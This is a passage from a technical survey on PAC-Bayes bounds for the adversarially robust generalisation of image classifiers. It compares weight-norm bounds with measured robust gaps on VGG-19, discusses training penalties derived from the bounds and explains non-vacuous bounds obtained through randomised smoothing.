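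The bound and the measurement must also concern the same kind of network. RobustBench excludes random predictions, so its figures describe fixed networks, while the usual PAC-Bayes bound covers a stochastic one. A stochastic network's robust error depends on whether the attacker sees which network was drawn. Suppose the posterior contains two networks with equal probability, and a different perturbation fools each of them. An attacker who sees the draw always succeeds, but one who must choose the perturbation beforehand succeeds only half the time. A PAC-Bayes bound on robust error, as defined earlier, allows for an attacker who sees the draw. The matching measurement draws the weights, attacks each drawn network separately and averages the results.

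Leaderboards report errors, whereas many papers bound the gap between training and test error. Such a bound should be compared with a gap measured using the same attack on the training and test images. Small changes in the test also matter. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and a reduced set of attacks, and its robust accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. That difference is negligible next to a vacuous bound but larger than the whole interval for the network of Zhang and colleagues.

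## How far do weight-norm bounds on robust error exceed what is measured?

On three standard image tasks, weight-norm bounds on robust error were between about 330,000 and 21 trillion times as large as the measured robust generalisation gap. Nobody proved a PAC-Bayes bound of this kind without extra assumptions until 2023, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights.

### The worst perturbation moves with the weights

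The proof for unaltered images adds noise to the weights and bounds how far the output scores move on a fixed image. Under attack, the image changes too, because the most damaging alteration depends on the weights. For a cat photograph, that alteration might darken the ears for the original network but brighten the background once the weights change slightly. A proof for attacked images therefore has to compare the original network's scores on one altered photograph with the noisy network's scores on another.

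Two permitted versions of a photograph can be 2ε apart, and the network can stretch that distance by up to the product of its spectral norms. In the earlier three-layer example, where this product is 8, an ε of 0.5 would let the scores differ by up to 8, while the margin threshold is 1. Using less noise doesn't solve the problem, because when two perturbations are almost equally damaging, even a tiny change in the weights can change which is worse.

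### Assuming a minimum gradient

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, restricted the problem to three specific attacks. The simplest, the fast gradient method, moves the image a distance ε in the direction of the loss gradient. They assumed that this gradient has a length of at least κ for every network in the class and every image within ε of the data. If the weight noise changes the gradient by a vector of length g, the altered image moves by at most 2εg/κ. Without a minimum length, even a small change to the gradient could reverse its direction.

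The resulting bound replaces B with B + ε and multiplies the main term of the ordinary bound by

1 + (ε/κ) · (Π sᵢ) · (s₁ + s₁s₂ + … + s₁s₂⋯s_d)

In the three-layer example, the sum in the last bracket is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14, so the factor is 1 + 112ε/κ. With ε = 0.5 and κ = 0.01, the factor is about 5,600, and the main term rises from about 1,600 to 8.9 million. As κ approaches zero, the factor and the bound both grow without limit.

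In an attack with several steps, the differences can compound. With the settings Farnia and colleagues used in their experiments, 15 steps of length 2ε/15, the factor in the same example is about 10⁴⁷.

A small κ is hard to rule out. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient is close to zero whenever the network assigns high probability to the correct class, which is also why PGD can stall. Farnia and colleagues plotted gradient lengths for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, after training it on CIFAR-10 with limited spectral norms, and concluded that the assumption seems to hold for such networks. But they measured the gradients at training images, while the theorem depends on the minimum gradient length over every point within ε of any possible image. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Each version of the theorem covers a single attack, so none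 of them bounds robust error.

### Following the margin instead of the image

Xiao and colleagues removed the assumption by tracking the worst-case margin, the smallest margin between two given classes over all permitted versions of an image. This margin changes only gradually, even when the worst perturbation changes abruptly.

The lemma extends a limit on margin changes from unaltered images to perturbed ones. If changing the weights from w to w′ moves the margin on any image z by at most A times the length of z, then it moves the worst-case margin within distance ε of an image x by at most A times (length of x + ε).

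To prove this, let z be the worst version of x for the old weights and z′ the worst version for the new ones. The new network's margin on z′ is no higher than its margin on z, because z is also a permitted version. Its margin on z exceeds the old network's margin on z by at most A times the length of z, so the worst-case margin can't rise by more than that. Swapping the two networks shows that it can't fall by more than A times the length of z′. Neither z nor z′ is longer than the length of x plus ε, so the worst-case margin changes by at most A times that sum.

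Suppose an attacker has only two options, which leave the old network with margins of 1.0 and 1.2. The new weights change these margins to 1.3 and 0.9. Each margin moves by 0.3 and the attacker switches to the second option, but the worst-case margin falls only from 1.0 to 0.9.

The lemma doesn't solve the original problem of limiting how far all the scores move, but it is enough because the step from the noisy networks back to the fixed one only requires every margin between two classes to shift by less than γ/2. The rest of the derivation by Neyshabur and colleagues is the same, with B + ε in place of B.

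This replacement raises the main term of the bound by only about 3% if the norms and margins stay the same. A CIFAR-10 image with colour values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 55.4, and the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value allows a change of length up to 1.74.

Xiao and colleagues extend the result to attacks not limited by a norm, such as rotations. Their bound for these attacks uses D, the length of the longest image the attacker can produce. If the attacker could swap a photograph for any other in the data, D would be no larger than B, so the bound on the gap would be the same as without an attack, and the strength of the attack would affect only the training term. For networks with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, sᵢ + 1 replaces sᵢ in the formula. This makes the main term 2.25 times as large in the three-layer example.

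Tighter analyses of weight noise should carry over to robust error in the same way if they bound the change in the margin on every image. Candidates include the sensitivity-matrix analysis of Yi and colleagues and its adaptation to graph neural networks in a June 2026 paper.

### Bounds and measured gaps for VGG-19

Xiao and colleagues computed the ordinary bound for VGG-19 networks with standard training and the robust bound for ones with adversarial training. VGG-19 is a convolutional image classifier with 19 layers of weights.

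| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured generalisation gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Ordinary bound (2017) | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Measured robust generalisation gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Robust bound with minimum gradient κ (2018) | NA | NA | NA |
| Robust bound without κ (2023) | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

A bound of 1 corresponds to a gap of 100 percentage points, so even the smallest value is more than 10,000 times too large to be informative. If the norms and margins stayed the same, bringing the robust bound for CIFAR-10 down to 1 would take about 1.8 × 10²⁶ training images instead of 50,000.

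The measured robust gap can be too high or too low, because the attack can fail on training images as well as on test images. This uncertainty is negligible compared with bounds of this size.

Dividing the figures by one another shows how poorly the bounds follow the change from ordinary to robust generalisation:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bound ÷ measured gap | 1.2 million | 15 billion | 1.4 trillion |
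| Robust bound ÷ measured robust gap | 330,000 | 120 billion | 21 trillion |
| Robust bound ÷ ordinary bound | 2.4 | 45 | 49 |
| Robust gap ÷ ordinary gap | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.3 |

The gap grows by the largest factor on MNIST, where the bound grows least. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable, since a gap of 23.61 points can grow only 4.2-fold before it reaches 100. In percentage points, the gap rises by 8.5, 42.2 and 55.2, which ranks the tasks in the same order as the increases in the bound do. With only three tasks, this agreement could easily be a coincidence.

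For each kind of training, the bounds also rank the three tasks correctly, but they fail when both the task and the training differ. The ordinary gap on CIFAR-10 and the robust gap on MNIST are almost equal, at 9.21 and 9.67 points, but the corresponding bounds differ by a factor of about 41,000.

### Do larger weight norms explain the gap?

Since ε adds so little, nearly all of the 45-fold increase on CIFAR-10 must come from the weight norms and margins. Xiao and colleagues found larger norms after adversarial training and think these norms, relative to the margins, probably contribute to poor robust generalisation. They also argue that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds, such as the factor containing κ, come from the proofs and don't explain the gap. The new theorem supports this argument because it gives a valid bound without those terms, but the evidence that larger norms cause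 the gap is much weaker.

Because the bound multiplies spectral norms over 19 layers, small differences in each layer can change it greatly. If the margins and the ratios Fᵢ/sᵢ stayed the same, spectral norms 22% higher in every layer would be enough to produce the 45-fold increase, and norms 5% higher would be enough for the 2.4-fold increase on MNIST.

An upper bound on robust error also doesn't show what causes the error. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the product of spectral norms grew with the number of training examples while test error fell, so larger norms don't always go with worse generalisation. Adversarial training also makes the task harder, because the network has to classify every permitted version of each image correctly.

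Changing the norms directly is a better test, and Farnia and colleagues did this with spectral normalisation. Whenever a layer's spectral norm exceeded a chosen limit during training, they scaled down its weights to bring the norm back to that limit. They tried 42 combinations of data, network and training method. The table shows the errors under attack of three CIFAR-10 networks that they trained against PGD, with perturbations of up to 5% of the average image length.

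| Network | Spectral norms | Training error | Test error under attack | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Free | 1% | 50% | 49 points |
| AlexNet | Limited | 8% | 38% | 30 points |
| Inception | Free | 1% | 47% | 46 points |
| Inception | Limited | 0% | 42% | 42 points |
| ResNet | Free | 1% | 51% | 50 points |
| ResNet | Limited | 0% | 45% | 45 points |

Limiting the norms reduced the robust gap in all three networks, so the norms probably play some part in it. For AlexNet, this worked better than weight decay, batch normalisation or dropout, three common ways to reduce overfitting. But while AlexNet's bound became about 100,000 times smaller, its robust gap shrank by only two fifths. The other two networks still fitted almost all the perturbed training images, and most of their gap remained. These experiments predate AutoAttack and used the same attack for training and testing,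 so the true robust errors may be higher.

### Training methods derived from the bounds

A vacuous bound can still suggest what to change during training. Its value then depends on how much the resulting method helps, which researchers have to measure separately.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, started from a form of the PAC-Bayes bound in which the divergence stands outside any square root. With Gaussian noise and a prior centred at zero, minimising this bound approximately amounts to minimising

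robust training loss + ‖w‖² / (2tσ₀²) + (σ₀²/2) · trace of the Hessian

Here w is the vector of all the weights, σ₀ is the spread of the prior, and t is a constant usually chosen in proportion to the number of training images. The trace of the Hessian adds up the curvature of the loss in every weight direction. Curvature determines how much noise in the weights raises the loss. For example, if the loss is the square of a single weight, the curvature is 2, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.01. Unlike the product of spectral norms, the trace describes the loss around the actual weights.

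Computing the trace for a whole network takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues penalised only the top layer's part, which is simply the squared length of the last hidden activations times the sum of p(1−p) over the class probabilities p. In a small three-layer network, penalising the top layer eventually reduced the whole network's trace almost as much as penalising all layers. With this shortcut, the training objective is no longer a strict upper bound.

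They tested the penalty on vision transformers, which apply the Transformer architecture to patches of an image. Some runs used standard adversarial training, and others used TRADES, a variant that trains on unaltered images and also penalises differences between the predictions for altered and unaltered images. The robust errors below come from the two APGD attacks in AutoAttack, at the usual ℓ∞ limits.

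| Task and network | Training | Test error, without → with penalty | Measured robust error, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-L16 | Standard adversarial | 24.6% → 24.2% | 55.9% → 51.2% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B16 | Standard adversarial | 27.8% → 28.7% | 61.0% → 57.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-L16 | TRADES | 22.2% → 29.9% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L16 | Standard adversarial | 12.6% → 13.0% | 39.2% → 38.3% |
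| CIFAR-10, Hybrid-L16 | Standard adversarial | 12.0% → 12.0% | 38.3% → 39.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Hybrid-L16 | TRADES | 38.7% → 33.6% | 69.4% → 65.9% |

The gains on ImageNet are large given that the penalty uses almost no extra memory and slows training only slightly. With TRADES, however, the ViT-L16 network misclassified many more unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the changes are smaller than the one percentage point that Wang and colleagues require to call a difference significant.

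*S2O*, a 2022 method extended in March 2026, builds directly on the lemma about worst-case margins. Its bound allows the noise on different weights to be correlated, and adds terms that depend on the correlations. However, the analyst chooses the noise, and these terms are smallest when the noise is independent. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer one trained network over another unless the noise has to reflect correlations in the network itself. *S2O* makes this connection by estimating the correlations from the curvature of the loss. After several approximations, this reduces to a penalty on correlations computed from last-layer activations.

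The table shows the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The robust gaps come from 20-step PGD.

| Penalty weight | Test error | Robust gap, PGD | Measured robust error, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% | 9.6 points | 52.9% |
| 0.05 | 16.8% | 8.2 points | 51.5% |
| 0.1 | 16.4% | 6.4 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 16.6% | 5.7 points | 52.2% |
| 0.3 | 17.1% | 5.1 points | 53.5% |
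| 0.4 | 17.5% | 5.5 points | 53.3% |

The smallest robust gap comes with the highest robust error under AutoAttack. A penalty weight of 0.3 reduces the gap by 4.4 points, but 3.0 of those points come from higher robust error on the training images. The other 1.5 come from lower test error under PGD, an improvement that doesn't appear under AutoAttack. A method that aims only to reduce the gap can therefore increase robust error. A weight of 0.05 lowers robust error by a modest but useful 1.4 points. The penalty lengthens training by about a fifth.

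Stronger baselines leave less room for improvement. Adding *S2O* reduced the robust error from 39.0% to 38.6% for a larger network trained with an extra million generated images. For another network that already used TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate harmful changes to its weights, adding *S2O* increased the robust error from 43.8% to 44.1%.

These results show that curvature and correlation penalties can help, but they don't confirm the bounds the penalties are based on. The penalties might work for reasons unrelated to the theorem, and both methods simplify the original formula considerably before using it.

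### Compressible networks

A loose bound can also be useful for ranking networks. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) bounded how much an attack can raise a network's average loss on new data, using the size of the perturbation and an upper limit on how far the layers can stretch it. The bound doesn't involve PAC-Bayes or training sets.

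Networks are easy to compress when a few directions or a few units dominate each weight matrix. If a matrix has a squared Frobenius norm of 400 and stretches only 100 directions, all equally, its spectral norm is 2. If it stretches only four directions equally, its spectral norm is 10, and an attacker who finds one of those four gets five times the effect that a perturbation of the same size could have in the first case.

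Barsbey and colleagues varied the rank of the weight matrices in a network with two hidden layers and found a correlation of 0.947 between the bound and the measured increase in loss under attack. This doesn't show how far the bound exceeds the measured increase, because multiplying every bound by a billion would leave the correlation unchanged. The researchers also varied one property within a single family of networks, so the result doesn't show that the bound could compare networks trained on different tasks.

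Other experiments support the proposed mechanism. In an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 units, Barsbey and colleagues concentrated the weight matrix in fewer directions while keeping its Frobenius norm fixed. Accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant directions. Compressibility also reduced robustness in larger convolutional networks and vision transformers, and the effect persisted under adversarial training.

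Compressibility can make a network easier to attack, even though it makes ordinary test error easier to bound. Compression gave some of the first informative PAC-Bayes bounds for networks, and the rank-based bounds of Ledent and colleagues also improve when a few directions dominate.

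## Can a bound on robust error be non-vacuous?

A bound on robust error can be non-vacuous for small perturbations of small images. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) reports PAC-Bayes bounds below 100% on robust error for MNIST and CIFAR-10. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) had already reported informative bounds for votes of decision trees, but on a weaker quantity than robust error.

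Both groups evaluated the PAC-Bayes theorem numerically, as Dziugaite and Roy did for unaltered images. The remaining obstacle was that the training term requires the worst perturbation of every training image. Viallard and colleagues replaced it with random perturbations. Mustafa and colleagues kept the worst case but changed the classifier so that they could bound it without a search.

### Averaging over perturbations

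Viallard and colleagues consider tasks with two classes, labelled −1 and +1. Each "voter" gives an input a score between −1 and +1. The weighted majority vote averages these scores, using the posterior as the weights, and predicts the sign of the average. For each example there is also a probability distribution over the permitted perturbations, which leads to two measures of error:

- The averaged risk is the probability that the vote misclassifies a new example after one random perturbation.
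- The averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of n random perturbations causes a misclassification.

The averaged risk is never above the averaged-max risk, which is never above robust error. The differences can be large. Suppose that for every image, 1% of the random perturbations fool the vote. The averaged risk is then 1%, the averaged-max risk with 100 draws is 63%, and the robust error is 100%, because an attacker needs only one perturbation per image that fools the vote.

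Viallard and colleagues prove that robust error exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of randomly perturbed and worst-case examples. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The result is hard to use because calculating the distance requires finding the worst-case perturbations, which is also what makes robust error hard to calculate.

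Their main theorem has the Langford–Seeger form. With m original examples,

kl(training risk ‖ true risk) ≤ (KL + ln((m+1)/δ)) / m

where both risks are averages over perturbations and over individual voters. The bound for the vote is twice the resulting limit. The number of perturbations per example does not appear, because 100 altered copies of one digit are not 100 independent examples.

The theorem also requires the distribution of perturbations to be fixed before the posterior is chosen. Viallard and colleagues therefore attacked the vote weighted by the prior, then made 100 versions of each attacked image by adding small uniform noise. A real attacker would target the final vote instead.

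The voters in the experiments were decision trees with smooth branching, which gradient methods can both train and attack. Each of the six tasks was to separate two classes from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. About 7,000 examples were used for the trees and the prior, and another 5,000 for the posterior and the bound. The table shows the three MNIST tasks, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 1. IFGSM is an iterative gradient attack like PGD, but without a random starting point.

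| Digits | Trained against | Attack | Averaged risk on test images | Error under the ordinary attack | Bound on averaged risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | PGD | PGD | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| 5 and 6 | PGD | PGD | 4.5% | 5.7% | 15.7% |
| 4 and 9 | PGD | PGD | 11.1% | 14.8% | 36.0% |
| 1 and 7 | No attack | IFGSM | 6.6% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| 5 and 6 | No attack | IFGSM | 8.9% | 14.3% | 20.4% |
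| 4 and 9 | No attack | IFGSM | 15.7% | 44.7% | 38.7% |

In the first three rows, the bounds are about two and a half to three times the error under attack, much tighter than bounds that are too large by factors in the billions. In the last row, the bound is 38.7%, but the ordinary attack causes errors on 44.7% of the test images. The theorem still holds because it limits only the averaged risk. However, this row is a counterexample to Viallard and colleagues' claim that their bounds also give guarantees on the classical robust error.

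The averaged-max risk comes closer to the worst case and has higher bounds. For the digits 1 and 7 with PGD training, the bound rises from 6.5% to 13.7%. For the undefended 4-and-9 vote, it is 77.6%, which is above the error under attack. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the bound will exceed the error under attack, since 100 random perturbations can all miss a harmful one.

### Randomised smoothing

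A bound on robust error itself needs a guarantee for every permitted perturbation. Mustafa and colleagues obtained such a guarantee from randomised smoothing, using the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) had analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Smoothing turns any base classifier into a new one, which returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give when independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every colour value.

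Suppose the most probable label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B. The smoothed prediction then stays the same for every change to the image with Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p. This R is the certified radius. With p_B = 1 − p_A it simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "cat", the radius is 0.64.

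The proof looks for the base classifier that a given shift of the image would hurt most. Among all classifiers that label the noisy copies "cat" with probability p_A, the worst one divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For a shift of length s, its probability of "cat" falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ )

With p_A = 90% and σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.3 lowers the probability to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where "cat" stops being the majority label. The probability falls no further for any other classifier that starts at the same value, so the guarantee covers every base network. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

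The noise is much larger than the attack. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, compared with a certified radius of 0.64. Ordinary training doesn't include images this noisy, so the base network has to be trained on them, and it still loses accuracy. On ImageNet, a smoothed network with σ = 0.25 had a test error of 33% and a certified error of 51% at radius 0.5. To certify anything useful at radius 3, Cohen and colleagues needed σ = 1, which raised the test error to 56% and gave a certified error of 88%.

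### A loss that treats uncertainty as error

Smoothing certifies predictions on individual images. Mustafa and colleagues extend the guarantee to new images by applying PAC-Bayes to a substitute loss. They draw the network's weights from the posterior once and keep them fixed while the network labels many noisy copies of an image. For a chosen radius R, the substitute loss is 0 if the smoothed network predicts the correct label with a certified radius of at least R. Otherwise the loss is 1, even if no harmful perturbation exists.

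The share of noisy copies that must receive the correct label depends on σ and R:

| Radius R | Required share, σ = 0.25 | Required share, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.87% | 93.3% |
| 1.0 | 99.997% | 97.7% |

Suppose R is 0.5, σ is 0.5 and a network labels 80% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph "cat". The smoothed prediction is correct, but the certified radius is 0.42, which is less than R, so the photograph counts as an error.

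The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, every posterior satisfies

robust error ≤ kl⁻¹( average substitute loss on training data, (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / n )

where kl⁻¹(q, c) is the largest p for which kl(q‖p) ≤ c, the numerical inversion used for unaltered images. The proof has two steps. The substitute loss is at least as large as the loss under the worst perturbation, for every network and every image. The substitute loss also lies between 0 and 1, so the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem applies to it.

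Smoothing the input also solves a problem that weight noise creates. An attack can change a linear classifier's score by up to the perturbation size times the length of its weight vector, and random noise makes that vector longer on average. If a weight vector of length 1 has 3,072 entries, adding noise of standard deviation 0.02 to each entry raises its typical length to 1.49, so an attack of the same size can change the score by about 49% more. Mustafa and colleagues prove this effect more generally for linear classifiers. Smoothing the input limits how fast the class probabilities can change, whatever the weights are.

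### Estimating the bound by sampling

Neither the average over the posterior nor the probabilities under input noise can be calculated exactly for a neural network. Mustafa and colleagues estimate both as follows:

1. Draw 300 networks from the posterior.
2. For each network and training image, label 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the prediction.
3. Label 10,000 fresh noisy copies, and use the number that received the predicted label to calculate a lower limit on its probability with 99.9% confidence.
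4. Count an error if the predicted label is wrong or if the lower limit is too small to certify the radius R.

The copies in step 3 must be new, because using the same copies to choose the most frequent label and estimate its probability would bias the estimate upwards. The count of errors then needs three corrections. The first allows for lower limits that are too high by chance and adds only about 0.1 percentage points. The second allows for drawing 300 networks instead of averaging over the whole posterior, and the third is the PAC-Bayes term. With the paper's settings, the final bound holds with 97% confidence.

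For CIFAR-10, for example, 15,000 images remain for the bound once those used for the prior are set aside. If the count gives an error of 40% and the divergence is 100 nats, the correction for sampling only 300 networks raises the limit to about 49%, and the PAC-Bayes term raises it to about 55%. Sampling too few networks therefore accounts for about 9 of the 15 added points. With 3,000 networks, the sampling correction would be about 3 points, but the computation would take ten times as long.

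The paper gives this correction in two forms. The appendix divides the logarithmic term by the number of sampled networks, which is right because the error comes from sampling networks. The main text divides it by the number of training examples, as does the same group's earlier workshop paper, *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (2023). If the plotted CIFAR-10 bounds used the main text's version, those near 50% are about eight percentage points too low. That would weaken the claim that the bounds are tight, but the corrected bounds in that range would still be non-vacuous.

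### Training a network that can be certified

An ordinary network would do badly on the substitute loss, so Mustafa and colleagues trained the posterior for it. They first trained the centre of the prior on 50% of the MNIST training images, or 70% of the CIFAR-10 ones, and started the posterior there. Training then repeated four steps:

1. Draw one set of weights from the current posterior.
2. For each image in a batch, run ten steps of PGD against the network's average output on four noisy copies.
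3. Add Gaussian noise to the altered images and compute the cross-entropy loss.
4. Adjust the centre and the spread of the posterior to lower the training objective.

The objective is a formula that is easier to differentiate than the inverted bound:

( √(loss + c) + √c )², with c = (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n

They gave the divergence only a tenth of its usual weight and raised the radius of the training attack to 1.0 over the first ten passes through the data. None of these shortcuts invalidates the final bound, which uses the sampling procedure and the full divergence.

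On CIFAR-10, a prior variance above 0.015 stopped the posterior from converging, while values below 0.01 gave no further improvement. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the prior often reached a training error near 0% but the posterior stayed at around 50%. The prior had probably overfitted its part of the data. A dropout rate of 20% worked best.

Mustafa and colleagues searched for good settings one at a time because training and certifying once on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors. A full certification runs 300 networks on 10,100 noisy copies of each of 15,000 images, which is about 45 billion classifications. Choosing a prior after comparing the resulting bounds strictly requires dividing δ among the candidates, but 1,000 candidates would add only 6.9 nats to the divergence.

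### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, two fully connected ones and about 4.8 million weights. The CIFAR-10 network had 13 convolutional layers, three fully connected ones and about 41 million weights. The paper plots the certified error on training data, the bound, and the certified error on test images against the radius. The bounds are non-vacuous for both networks and, in the paper's words, "barely exceed the test certificates". The difference between the training certificate and the bound was similar for the two networks, although the CIFAR-10 network had more than eight times as many weights.

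Adversarial training lowered the certified error without widening this difference much. Mustafa and colleagues had expected a larger difference, because classifying altered images correctly is harder. In the fixed VGG-19 networks of Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, the robust gap was several times the ordinary gap. However, the two results concern different classifiers, and the penalty on the divergence keeps the smoothed networks close to an already trained prior. When Mustafa and colleagues removed the penalty on CIFAR-10, the training error improved but the bounds became vacuous.

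The best settings depend on the radius. Training against stronger attacks improved the CIFAR-10 bounds at larger radii but made them worse below 0.2. Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.25 improved the bounds at small radii but made them sharply worse from a radius of about 0.7. The sampling procedure explains most of this deterioration. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies of an image receive the same label, the lower limit on that label's probability is only 99.93%, so the largest radius the procedure can certify is about 3.2σ. This is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Beyond that radius, every image counts as an error. Using ten times as many noisy copies would increase the largest certifiable radius only to about 3.8σ.

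In another CIFAR-10 experiment, fixed networks trained without noise had an error under PGD that was higher than the smoothed networks' certified error on training data. Apart from sampling error, the first figure is a lower bound on robust error and the second is an upper bound, so the smoothed networks were more robust. But networks trained on noise-free images gave no reasonable certificates when Mustafa and colleagues smoothed them afterwards.

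### Close to the certificate, but not necessarily low

A bound can be tight even when the classifier is poor. If 70% of test images counted as errors and the bound were 73%, the PAC-Bayes analysis would add only 3 points, but the guarantee would still allow the classifier to fail on nearly three quarters of new images. The claim that the bounds barely exceed the test certificates concerns only this gap.

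Certified error can be well above robust error, so a bound close to certified error may still be far from robust error. The bounds on VGG-19 were compared with gaps measured under attack, so part of the improvement since then comes from comparing bounds with certified error instead.

A held-out test would be simpler here too. One could draw a new network from the posterior for each of 10,000 test images, compute the substitute loss once per image, and add 1.2 percentage points for sampling error at 95% confidence. This would avoid the correction for drawing only 300 networks and take about 1/450 as many classifications as the full CIFAR-10 certification.

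The learned prior was necessary. With a prior chosen independently of the data, the CIFAR-10 posterior did no better than random guessing. On MNIST, learning the prior considerably reduced the gap and the certified training error. The distance from random initial weights already loosens the bound for unaltered images, and classifying noisy, attacked images is a harder task.

### Where the product of spectral norms went

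The bound of Xiao and colleagues contains the product of the network's spectral norms, and that of Mustafa and colleagues doesn't. If the prior and the posterior have the same noise scale σ_w for every weight, the main term of the newer bound is roughly

√( Σ ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ⁰‖² / (σ_w² n) )

where Wᵢ⁰ and Wᵢ are the centres of the prior and the posterior for layer i, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The factor 1/σ_w takes the place of the product.

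The weight-norm derivation and that of Mustafa and colleagues both start from a divergence proportional to 1/σ_w². In the weight-norm derivation, the σ_w permitted by the worst-case argument shrinks as the product of weight norms grows, so the product enters the bound. Mustafa and colleagues instead choose σ_w freely and measure the harm from the noise by running noisy networks on the training images. Their bound uses no worst-case formula for this harm, though too much noise raises the training term.

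In the earlier three-layer example, the derivation allowed noise of only about two millionths per weight. The noise in the CIFAR-10 prior was many thousands of times larger, and for the same displacement the divergence is smaller by the square of that ratio. Large spectral norms can still loosen the bound, because a network that amplifies small changes may tolerate little noise, but only to the extent that they affect the network's response to actual images.

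Mustafa and colleagues suggest that averaging over weights smooths the error in the same way that averaging over noisy images smooths a classifier, and that this smoothing could be the main reason bounds for stochastic networks can be non-vacuous.

### What the bound does not cover

The guarantee applies only if the weights are drawn at random from the posterior and the label is chosen by a vote over noisy copies of each image. It does not cover the fixed network at the centre of the posterior, with or without input noise. In practice, the vote uses a limited number of copies and may have to abstain when two labels get similar numbers of votes. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the system abstain often by using a perturbation just inside the certified radius.

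The guarantee directly covers only ℓ2 perturbations. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per colour value allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, which exceeds the maximum certifiable radius of 1.6 for σ = 0.5. With the settings Mustafa and colleagues used, the method therefore couldn't certify any image against the standard ℓ∞ attack, even if the network labelled every noisy copy correctly. An ℓ2 radius of 1 does guarantee robustness to changes of up to about 4.6/255 in every colour value.

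The units of the radius also matter. Mustafa and colleagues standardised their images by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 colour values between 0 and 1. If they added noise and measured the radius after this step, a radius of 1 is only about 0.25 in the original units, half the common ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

A bound at one radius also gives no guarantee at larger radii. Each radius needs its own substitute loss, and the bound rises with the radius until it reaches 100% at the ceiling.

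### Work since 2024

Later papers have extended the theory more than they have lowered the bounds. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) studies a single vote over both weight noise and input noise. This removes one limitation of the earlier bound, because the vote's prediction is fixed rather than changing with each draw of the weights.

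Their proof limits the effect of the noise with the same kind of worst-case argument that Neyshabur and colleagues use, so the bound again depends on the spectral norms. Larger norms raise the bound and reduce the noise the theorem permits, which shrinks the certified radius. With the values from the three-layer example, the permitted noise is about 0.3 millionths. The radius is then below one millionth even if the vote is 99.9% to 0.1%, and the bound is vacuous.

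In their experiments, Jin and colleagues instead chose the largest noise that lowered accuracy by about 2% on MNIST and about 5% on the other data sets. They added a penalty that makes the rows of the weight matrices less similar, which lowers the spectral norms. The penalty modestly improved certified accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This accuracy is based on certificates for test images and is not a value of the PAC-Bayes bound. The penalty lengthened training by at most 3.3% in the three cases they timed.

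Other extensions change the type of error or model. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) bounds a smoothed classifier's error on its worst class, an error that an average over classes can hide. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) returns to fixed networks and bounds how much weight noise can change the worst-case margin on a perturbed graph. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses a model simple enough that the worst-case loss has an exact formula, so computing the training term requires neither an attack nor smoothing.

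## Do PAC-Bayes bounds grow with network width?

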